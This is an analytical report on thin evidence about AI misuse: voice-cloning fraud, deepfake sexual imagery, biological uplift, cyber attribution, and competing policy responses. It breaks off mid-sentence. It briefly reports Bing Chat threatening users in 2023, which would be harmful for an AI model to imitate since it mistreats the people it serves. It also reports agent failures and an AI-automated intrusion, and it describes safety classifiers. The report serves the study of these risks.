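# Gaps in the evidence on AI risks: misuse prevalence, biological uplift and cyber attribution

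## What counts as evidence of AI misuse, and what is missing

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from accidents and malfunctions. Fraudsters clone the voices of relatives and company executives to trick people into sending money. School students generate sexual images of their classmates. Hackers, some of them linked to states, use AI to write parts of their attack code. Governments also worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody seriously disputes that the frauds, the images and the AI-assisted hacking occur, but little is known about how often they occur, how much damage they do and how much of it would have happened without AI.

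The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of what is missing. It reviews research published before December 2025, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Overall, it finds that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are "remains limited for most risks". The gaps differ by area.

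Researchers lack a count of how often AI is misused to make fake content. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which collect reported cases, mostly from the news, and few researchers have surveyed whole populations. Experts agree especially little about the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion, sabotage, and child sexual abuse material in schools.

Biology has many test results but hardly any evidence for estimating risk from them. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and the law limits what researchers may try. Developers publish their own results in varying detail, or withhold them as too sensitive.

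In cybersecurity, evidence that attackers use AI comes from many incident reports and from threat intelligence, the accounts that security firms and AI companies publish of the attackers they track. Bengio and colleagues write that "these sources rarely allow for confident attribution", because a rise in attacks may have nothing to do with AI.

### From capability to harm

Several things have to happen between a model that could help a criminal and a victim who has lost money. The model must be able to do something useful, somebody must try to use it for harm, the attempt must succeed, and the success must do damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this chain into a multiplication. For one kind of attack:

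expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 200 criminals each try a certain fraud five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $50,000 each time they succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $1 million in losses a year.

The formula has no term for the model's capability, which affects risk only through the four factors: AI can increase the number of criminals, how often each one tries, their chance of success, or the harm each success causes. Murray and colleagues therefore object to the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do but none for the risk itself.

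Most attacks have several steps that must all work, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five independent steps, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this to about 6%, while a model that raises every step to 90% raises it to about 59%. A very high score on one skill can therefore matter less than moderate help with every step.

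Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could, in the worst case, be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. Murray and colleagues have so little data on realised harm that they rely on structured expert judgement for many of the numbers.

For an existing crime, an analyst can ask how much AI changed each factor. This is harder when AI lets unskilled people do something they could not do before, because the earlier number of such attackers was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The companion paper on cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), treats choosing realistic figures for these newcomers as a separate problem. The same difficulty is central in biology, where experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or makes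 novices dangerous.

### Which evidence bears on which link

No single method covers the whole chain. The table uses voice-cloning fraud as an example and lists the question that each kind of evidence could answer.

| Link in the chain | Kind of evidence | Question it could answer about voice-cloning fraud |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Benchmarks | How often do listeners take the clone for the real speaker? |
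| What people can do with the model | Uplift studies | Do volunteers with the tool fool more listeners than volunteers without it? |
| What people attempt | Usage logs | How many users try to clone a voice without permission? |
| What succeeds | Forensics and incident reports | Was the voice on this call synthetic, and did the victim pay? |
| What harm follows | Victim surveys | What share of adults lost money this way last year, and how much? |

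A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score a model. Bengio and colleagues cite one on which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Such scores can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the questions, or understate it if the testers gave it poor tools. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. In 2025, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one.

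Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. If 20 out of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory exercise with the internet, and 30 out of 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this difference, ideally by assigning people to the two groups at random. The alternative has to be realistic, because a comparison with people who have nothing at all would count help that a search engine could have given as uplift from the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore defines uplift relative to the documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already get. It finds few uplift studies of harmful tasks, and criticizes the existing ones, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples,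 missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

In biology, a realistic test might break the law or a weapons treaty. Its results could also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that need similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They then have to judge how well success at the proxy task predicts success at the real one.

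Usage logs are an AI provider's records of what users asked its models and what the models did. They are the most direct evidence of attempted misuse, but they cover only the provider's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot see how it is used.

A count from the logs also needs a denominator to become a rate. Ten thousand accounts banned for fraud would be 1% of a million accounts but 0.001% of a billion. The right denominator depends on the question. Dividing by the number of AI users gives the share of them who commit fraud, but finding the share of frauds that involve AI requires the total number of frauds, which no AI company is in a position to count.

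Prevalence is the share of a defined population that is affected by something, or engages in it, in a defined period. Surveys can measure it because they reach people who never reported what happened to them. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Bengio and colleagues give no period for the figure, so it cannot be used as a yearly rate. Surveys can also miss AI misuse because victims often cannot tell that AI was involved. In one study of cloned voices, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. A fraud victim deceived by such a clone would report the fraud without mentioning AI.

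### Three meanings of attribution

In cybersecurity, "attribution" can refer to any of three questions, and the answer to one seldom settles another.

Actor attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. In January 2022, the WhisperGate operation attacked Ukrainian government bodies. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, follow the changing assessments of researchers at Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike, and the technical and intelligence reports that traced the operation to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Such attribution relies on the tools and habits that distinguish one group from another. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers' techniques could converge as they adopt AI agents, leaving analysts with less evidence to tell groups apart.

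AI-use attribution means establishing whether attackers used AI in a particular attack, and for what. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The developer was unusually well placed to know this. An investigator who has only the victim's computers may be able to identify the attacker without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code.

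Trend attribution means establishing how much AI contributed to a change in the number or harm of attacks. By one industry count, attacks on people's login identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, since models are clearly capable of the work and several sources describe attackers using them for it. This is a reasonable argument for some contribution, but it does not show how large the contribution was. Even a hundred confirmed cases of AI use would not show that, because the criminals might have launched the same attacks without AI. Better detection can also raise the count when the number of attacks has not changed.

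### What a documented case proves

One solid case is enough to show that a type of AI misuse happens, but cases collected as they come to light can't establish how often it happens, however many there are.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 published failures by AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a code editor or an email account. The cases include both accidents and attacks. The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where somebody only showed that harm was possible. Realised harm appears in 184 cases (38%).

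The 38% figure depends on the mix of cases collected, so it does not measure danger. Of the 202 cases that surfaced as attacks or failures in the field, 179 involved realised harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 that researchers disclosed to vendors or demonstrated themselves. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the overall percentage would have fallen even though no one would have been safer. The choice of sources also affects the percentage. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the harmful share was 24%, but it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten most prolific sources. They do not present any of these figures as a failure rate, and they note that NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports has the same limitation.

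Trends in reported cases can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 frauds occur in one year and victims report 5% of them, producing 50 reports. The next year 500 frauds occur, but publicity raises the reporting rate to 20%, producing 100 reports. Reports have doubled even though fraud has halved, and nobody could tell this from the reports without an independent estimate of the reporting rate.

For the same reason, a missing record proves little. Companies and individuals often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, and a criminal running an open-weight model at home leaves no log with any provider. A lack of reports is informative only when someone would almost certainly have noticed the event. Murray and colleagues make this exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, though that bound may not hold for later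 models. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) sensibly advises public bodies not to dismiss a harm because the data are incomplete, or to overstate what anyone knows about it. Press coverage can still serve as an early warning.

### How quickly the evidence ages

Even a sound measurement describes only the models and users at the time it was made. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that in January 2026, the best model on software tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human engineer five hours. By December, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. ChatGPT grew from over 900 million weekly users in February to over 1.2 billion in December, according to OpenAI figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

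Both changes make old figures less reliable. If reports of ChatGPT misuse had risen by a third over those months, the rate per user would not have changed. Uplift studies go out of date even faster, because each result applies to one model, and Bengio and colleagues already describe the earlier biology studies as outdated. A trial that takes a year to design, run and publish will describe a model that most people have stopped using. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means relying on weak evidence and waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

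## Three views on what governments should do while evidence is thin

Governments face an evidence dilemma. Waiting may leave people exposed to harm, but Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. Their report recommends no policies, and people who broadly accept its account of the evidence draw three different conclusions from it. Some would restrict AI only where someone has measured a harm. Others would act against the most severe risks before anyone has proof of them. A third group would start with rules whose main purpose is to produce the missing evidence.

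The camps overlap. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) found little evidence that AI was making biological attacks more likely. Its co-authors included Stephen Casper of MIT, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Two months later, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued against demanding strong evidence before regulation, and quoted Bommasani and Kapoor among the people who make that demand. Casper's positions are consistent, because someone can think that the evidence for a danger is weak and also that weak evidence is a poor reason to wait.

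### Restrict only on measured harm

This position had its most public success in California in 2024. The state legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A few months later Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more precise, arguing that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote all three to dispute them.

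Casado's test is reasonable for crimes that already exist. A prosecutor can charge someone who clones a voice to steal money under the same fraud laws as someone who imitates it. Anyone who proposes a new law for AI should be able to name a harm that existing laws don't cover.

Peppin and colleagues applied much the same test to biology. They reviewed the available studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, and concluded that the models of the day gave no meaningful advantage over the internet. They also thought the studies asked too narrow a question, because information comes early in a long chain of steps. An attacker must also obtain materials, produce a live organism in a laboratory, test it and release it, and nobody had studied whether better information led to success at these later steps. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain before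 governments required companies to run particular tests, but they warned that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible". Their findings are out of date, because they concern models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and researchers have since run trials with much stronger ones, but their point about the chain still holds.

In cybersecurity, some holders of this view think AI may reduce the harm. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers rely on deception, because they must enter a system and manipulate it without being noticed, while defenders have to detect them. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but, Maschmeyer argues, poor at original deception. The defenders' advantage should be greatest where the stakes are highest, because large organisations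 have more data for their defensive systems to analyse and attacks on them require the most cunning.

Maschmeyer accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient, letting them do more with less work, but doubts that it makes them more effective, meaning better at reliably getting into a chosen target and achieving something there. In the 2025 intrusion campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, the attackers chose about 30 targets and got into only a few. They relied almost entirely on well-known tools, which good defences can recognise. In February 2026 a security firm reported that a small group using Claude and ChatGPT had taken 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month before that intrusion, human hackers using traditional methods had taken more than 15 times as much from it.

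These cases are few, and as Maschmeyer notes, the companies that reported them gave almost no technical detail. A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because in the risk formula of Murray and colleagues the number of attempts counts for as much as the chance that each one succeeds. Criminals who can make ten times as many attempts can therefore fail far more often and still do as much harm. Maschmeyer concedes most of this, and says AI will probably give cybercrime "a major boost" because criminals can choose victims with poor defences. The theory therefore applies mainly to conflict between states. Even there, it holds only if defenders also adopt AI and repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them, and if the limits on deception are intrinsic to language models. The last condition seems the most doubtful, given how fast the models improved during 2026.

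Daniel Castro took this view in September 2026 in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. By then, the heads of several leading AI companies had come out in favour of slowing development. Castro mainly disputes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Castro finds no empirical basis for any such number, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate and no model that converts today's capabilities into a probability. Researchers can measure fraud and cyberattacks, however, and Castro wants serious investment in security, testing and monitoring. But Castro opposes slowing the technology down. Better models would give defenders better tools for finding software flaws and testing safeguards, so slowing progress could reduce safety as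 well as economic growth.

Premature rules can also target the wrong models. In 2023 a US executive order set a threshold, based on the computation used in training, for models trained mainly on biological data. Peppin and colleagues point out that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, that specialised biological models need relatively little computation, and that developers could easily manipulate the definition of a biological model. Such a rule can burden developers of harmless models while missing a dangerous one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

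Castro also recalls two false alarms: the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world, and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. The collider is an imperfect precedent for AI, though, because physicists had a good answer to that fear. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, and there is no comparable natural record for AI.

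In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is fairly calm about AI and hacking because past losses have been modest. NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the main objection in the same article. She says that people have never used systems like these before, so no database of past losses covers them, and "we might feel safer than we are". Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had completed nine missions. That record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth launch, in 1986, which killed the crew.

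Castro would reply that uncertainty about a catastrophe justifies research into it, and that a government can support this research without restricting anything yet. This is a fair answer for harms that happen often. If a government waits a year for better figures on voice-cloning fraud, more people may lose money in the meantime, but the government can correct its course once it has the figures. The answer is much weaker for a harm that might happen once and kill a great many people.

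### Act before proof

People who favor acting early argue that harm may arrive before clear evidence of it does. The UN's scientific panel on AI described this as the central problem for governments in a preliminary report published in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

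Waiting for measurement does not work for rare disasters, because it in effect means waiting for the disaster to happen. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of a biological attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. They are worth their cost if the chance of an attack without them is above 0.02% a year. The historical record cannot show whether it is. Even if the chance were 14% a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going twenty years without an attack. Twenty years without an attack is therefore compatible with a risk hundreds of times higher than the level at which the safeguards become worth their cost.

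Three leading developers followed similar reasoning about their own models in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. Its policy required these protections for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below a danger threshold. Anthropic worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they could otherwise. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out".

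The measures were narrow. Additional AI systems, called classifiers, monitored requests and answers in real time and blocked a limited class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They targeted sustained help with making a weapon, not single, commonly available facts. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters from theft. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

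In July, OpenAI activated its own biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such protections. The Decoder reported that in August, Google found its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model might have reached an early-warning threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google took precautions while it continued to evaluate the model.

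This shows only that the companies' tests could no longer demonstrate that the models were safe, not that the models were dangerous. The quality of the tests could be part of the reason. The episode is better evidence about the cost of caution. Anthropic (2026) reported, when it announced a new version of its safety policy, that it had put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. That is the company's own judgement, but it suggests that some precautions are cheap enough to take on weak evidence.

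Casper and colleagues also argue from history that delay benefits industry. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, they write, affected industries promoted biased science and insisted there was not yet enough evidence to act. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside Lofgren's letter on SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of doubt and later turned against it.

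The statements are similar, but the similarity proves less than Casper and colleagues suggest. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed. For AI-enabled biological attacks, much of the evidence is missing. A sincere sceptic can also use the same words as a paid one. The ozone layer is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and how that prediction led people to look for it.

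Both sides also use history selectively. Castro chooses warnings that turned out to be wrong, while Casper and colleagues choose ones that turned out to be right. Nobody has counted all serious warnings about new technologies and worked out what share came true, so neither list can show how likely the next warning is to be correct.

A harder objection to acting early is that the arithmetic used to support it can justify almost anything. If the imagined attack did a thousand times more damage, the same $100 million would be worth spending even if the yearly chance of an attack were one in five million, and nobody could show that the chance was lower than that. A government that accepted every such calculation would have had to shut down the collider. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence for a similar reason,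 which is that there are no past data to calibrate them against.

The best reply is to require more than a large estimate of harm before acting. Biological weapons have a known mechanism and a history. The Soviet Union ran a weapons programme, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The cost of the response also matters. A general slowdown of AI that halved the risk but cost $100 billion a year would be worth the price only if the chance of an attack exceeded 20% a year, a thousand times the threshold for the cheaper safeguards. Precaution of this kind therefore supports filters on dangerous biology far more readily than a halt to development, at least where misuse is the only concern.

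Supporters can also make their forecasts easier to check. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. They note that government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

So far, precautions have depended mostly on companies' own choices, and Anthropic acknowledges the limits of this. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But because nobody could say for certain whether its models had crossed the threshold, it could make only a weak case to them. It also expects that no company will be able to implement some of the stronger safeguards that future models may need on its own.

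The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would use the law instead. Its *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before a model's release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt its deployment. Requiring that evidence would shift the burden of proof to the developer, where Anthropic had placed it voluntarily.

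### Make rules that produce evidence

The third group thinks the other two are arguing about the wrong kind of rule. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces information and costs much less.

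They propose 15 objectives for such rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have to register them with the government, assess their risks, commission an independent assessment, report serious incidents, and monitor how people use the models after release. Governments would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. Other objectives protect whistleblowers and set up public institutes to study AI. Governments could adopt any of these objectives without first agreeing on which risk is the most serious, because the objectives apply to all risks alike.

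The argument rests on the claim that a company with no duty to document dangers may be better off not writing them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side win a lawsuit. A duty to keep records removes the advantage of staying silent. If courts could also compare developers' records, each developer would have a reason to match its more careful competitors. Casper and colleagues give an example from 2023, when there was no such duty and Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive with some users and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

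The case for computation thresholds also depends on which of the two kinds of rule they are used for. They are a poor way to decide which models to ban, for the reasons Peppin and colleagues gave. Casper and colleagues defend them as a way to decide who must register, because a badly placed threshold would make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. That defence seems right for registration but weaker for independent risk assessments, which cost much more than filling in a form.

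Bommasani starts from a sceptical position and reaches similar conclusions. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". That wording leaves room for measures that commit a government to little. They support registration, testing, incident reporting and monitoring. They also ask for research on marginal risk and for a plan that matches possible policies to different conditions. Such a plan is attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree now on what to do if it does.

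Casper and colleagues call the article's milestones "unworkably vague" and warn that industry could use similar language to stall. They add that the article did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, which included jobs at AI companies or stakes in them. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the proposals are good. The two groups disagree less about the proposals than the quarrel suggests.

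Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) question how much governments need to predict. Their opinion piece, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, appeared on the OECD's AI policy site in December 2026 and does not represent the OECD's views. A risk in the usual sense has a probability and a severity that someone can estimate. Under uncertainty, at least one of these is unknown. Governments may know, for example, that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but not know how much more often attacks will happen across an economy.

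Régis and colleagues advise governments in this position to make society more resilient by reducing its weak points, limiting how far damage spreads, and keeping the ability to change course as knowledge improves. Their advice goes beyond gathering evidence but, like gathering evidence, is useful whichever forecast is right. A hospital with tested backups recovers sooner from a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI. Castro, who wants a national effort to use AI for cyber defence, would find this the least objectionable part of the debate.

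Industry usually objects that rules meant to produce evidence are a burden and a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also argue that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. Their reply answers the worry about heavier regulation better than it answers the worry about burden, since a small developer may have promised nothing and have no staff for the work.

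The more serious objection is that rules which only produce information do not stop anyone from misusing a model while the information comes in, and it may come in too late to use. Anthropic gives an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. This experience also counts against plans that make a policy depend on a future finding, since Anthropic's own policy did so and the finding never became clear.

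Supporters can answer that incident reports and usage logs accumulate every day, much faster than results from a laboratory trial, and that a government with access to them could follow changes as they happen. Few governments had tried this by February 2025, when Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on 15 measures. Only the European Union required companies to report on the use and effects of their models after release, and none fully required independent risk assessments. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one of the measures, a government AI institute. The approach had therefore barely been tested, though lawmakers in several places have since passed reporting requirements.

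A government that requires reports must still decide whether a model of uncertain danger may go on sale while it reads them. If the concern is ordinary fraud, it can reasonably allow the sale. If the concern is dangerous biology, the low cost of the 2025 safeguards makes it sensible to require something similar while the studies continue, and to drop the requirement if they show it is unnecessary.

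### The facts that divide them

Knowing a few facts, starting with how common misuse is, would reduce much of the disagreement. If AI plays a part in only a small share of fraud and sexual abuse imagery, better enforcement of existing laws may do more good than new rules for AI. If the share is large and growing, those who want measured harm before restricting AI will have that evidence and should accept restrictions that work. This is probably the easiest dispute to settle with data, because there are many victims and surveys can reach them.

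In biology, the case for regulation depends on whether AI adds real danger beyond what the internet and ordinary training already provide. Peppin and colleagues thought in 2024 that even if models supplied better information, the obstacles that remain after someone has it would keep the risk low. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 were not confident enough of that to rely on it. Evidence that novices with AI still fail at the practical steps would favour lighter rules, but waiting would be very hard to defend if studies showed them succeeding.

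People disagree about whether AI is driving the increase in cyberattacks and who suffers from it. If Maschmeyer's theory is right, crime against poorly defended victims should grow while well-defended organisations become harder to attack, and investigators could check whether this happens. A run of successful AI-driven attacks on well-defended organisations would undermine the case for relying on better defences alone. If something other than AI is causing the increase, limits on AI models would do little to reverse it.

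The remaining question, which affects all the others, is whether anyone can trust the evidence that companies hold. AI companies have the logs of attempted misuse and many of the test results, but they also have reasons to distort them. A company that fears regulation may understate a danger. Maschmeyer suspects that Anthropic overstated the danger in its account of the 2025 intrusions, since a seller of AI gains when people believe its product can do the work of a team of expert hackers. Company data could answer much of what is in dispute if independent investigators can check the records. Otherwise, a government that requires more reports will receive more claims it can't verify.

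## How often AI is used for fraud and sexual abuse imagery

People outside the AI companies have tried to measure AI misuse by collecting news stories, surveying victims, counting complaints to police and hotlines, and sampling the images that a model posts publicly. The evidence is strongest for sexual images, because researchers have surveyed large numbers of people about them. The evidence on fraud comes almost entirely from news stories and complaints, both of which miss most cases.

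### News stories

The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,660 records on 5 December 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 6,900 records, about 50% more than 2025.

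The OECD's AI monitor is almost entirely automated. A news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, hazards, where one plausibly could, and everything else. The models classify a summary of the event and then each article about it, and the event gets the label given to the majority of its articles. Another model merges records that seem to cover the same event. The OECD does not check whether the stories are true.

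Each record is therefore a news event, whatever the size of the harm. In early December 2026, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. That counted as one record, as did an estimate that AI-enabled fraud costs Brazil up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Of the eight records dated 5 December on the monitor's page that day, five were hazards, including one about a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Two records from the day before describe the same fall in the price of bitcoin.

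The count also depends on how much journalists write about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though their number has risen. That share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, so the decline isn't evidence that AI is getting safer. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, when it replaced an older classifier with language models and began reclassifying its earlier records to match. Some of the growth between 2024 and 2025 could come from that change.

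Growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges in a footnote, but its summary of the evidence on misuse still begins "Many incidents and rapid growth".

The AI Incident Database is smaller. Contributors submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same case. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) counted 869 incidents in the database as of January 2025, based on 4,406 reports. According to Booth (2026), there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

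Between February and April 2026, the editors added 109 incidents to the database, including 22 scams that used synthetic media and 11 cases of synthetic sexual abuse or harassment. Many of the 109 were older cases that Atherton found by searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of those date from 2023 or 2024. Plotting the records by date of entry would therefore show a false surge in Balkan fraud in spring 2026.

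The database added about 36 incidents a month over that period, while the OECD's monitor added nearly 600. They differ mainly in which incidents they include and how they search for them. Neither collection gives a rate, but both are useful for learning how a scam works. Several of the Balkan cases, for instance, used fake videos of well-known local doctors to sell creams and blood-pressure remedies, which is useful to know for anyone running a public warning campaign.

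### What victims report in surveys

The survey behind the 2.2% figure that Bengio and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring a rate. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. The figure is the share who said that, since they turned 18, someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video of them, meaning a video in which AI has put their face into a sexual scene. People often describe it as the share of adults of whom someone has generated intimate images, but the question covered only videos and also counted sharing and threats to share.

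*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a second paper from the same survey, shows how much the question's wording matters. It reports answers to a broader question about nude or sexual images made by digitally altering a person's face or body. The question covered still images as well as videos, and ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

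| What respondents said had happened to them since the age of 18 | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way | 8.0% |
| Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them | 2.2% |
| Someone made a deepfake sexual video of them | 1.2% |
| Someone posted or sent such a video | 1.3% |
| Someone threatened to post or send such a video | 1.2% |

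This survey supports two figures, 8% and 1.2%, and a campaigner or a sceptic could truthfully quote whichever suited their case. Neither figure measures AI-made still images separately, which are what "nudify" apps produce. The survey's date is a bigger limitation, because it took place before those apps had spread widely and two and a half years before Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began editing photographs on request.

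A more recent figure for children comes from a joint study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The number must be an estimate scaled up from a sample, since nobody interviewed 1.2 million victims, so errors in that sample also affect the estimate.

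UNICEF added that in some countries the figure amounted to 1 child in 25. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reported this as the rate for all 11 countries together, which would mean they had only 30 million children between them in the groups the study covered. The rate applies to the worst-affected countries, so governments elsewhere can't rely on it as an estimate for their own.

### How a small error distorts a small rate

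Surveys of rare events have a weakness that surveys of common ones do not. Nearly everyone who answers is unaffected, so even a few careless or mistaken answers among them can outnumber the real victims. The relationship is:

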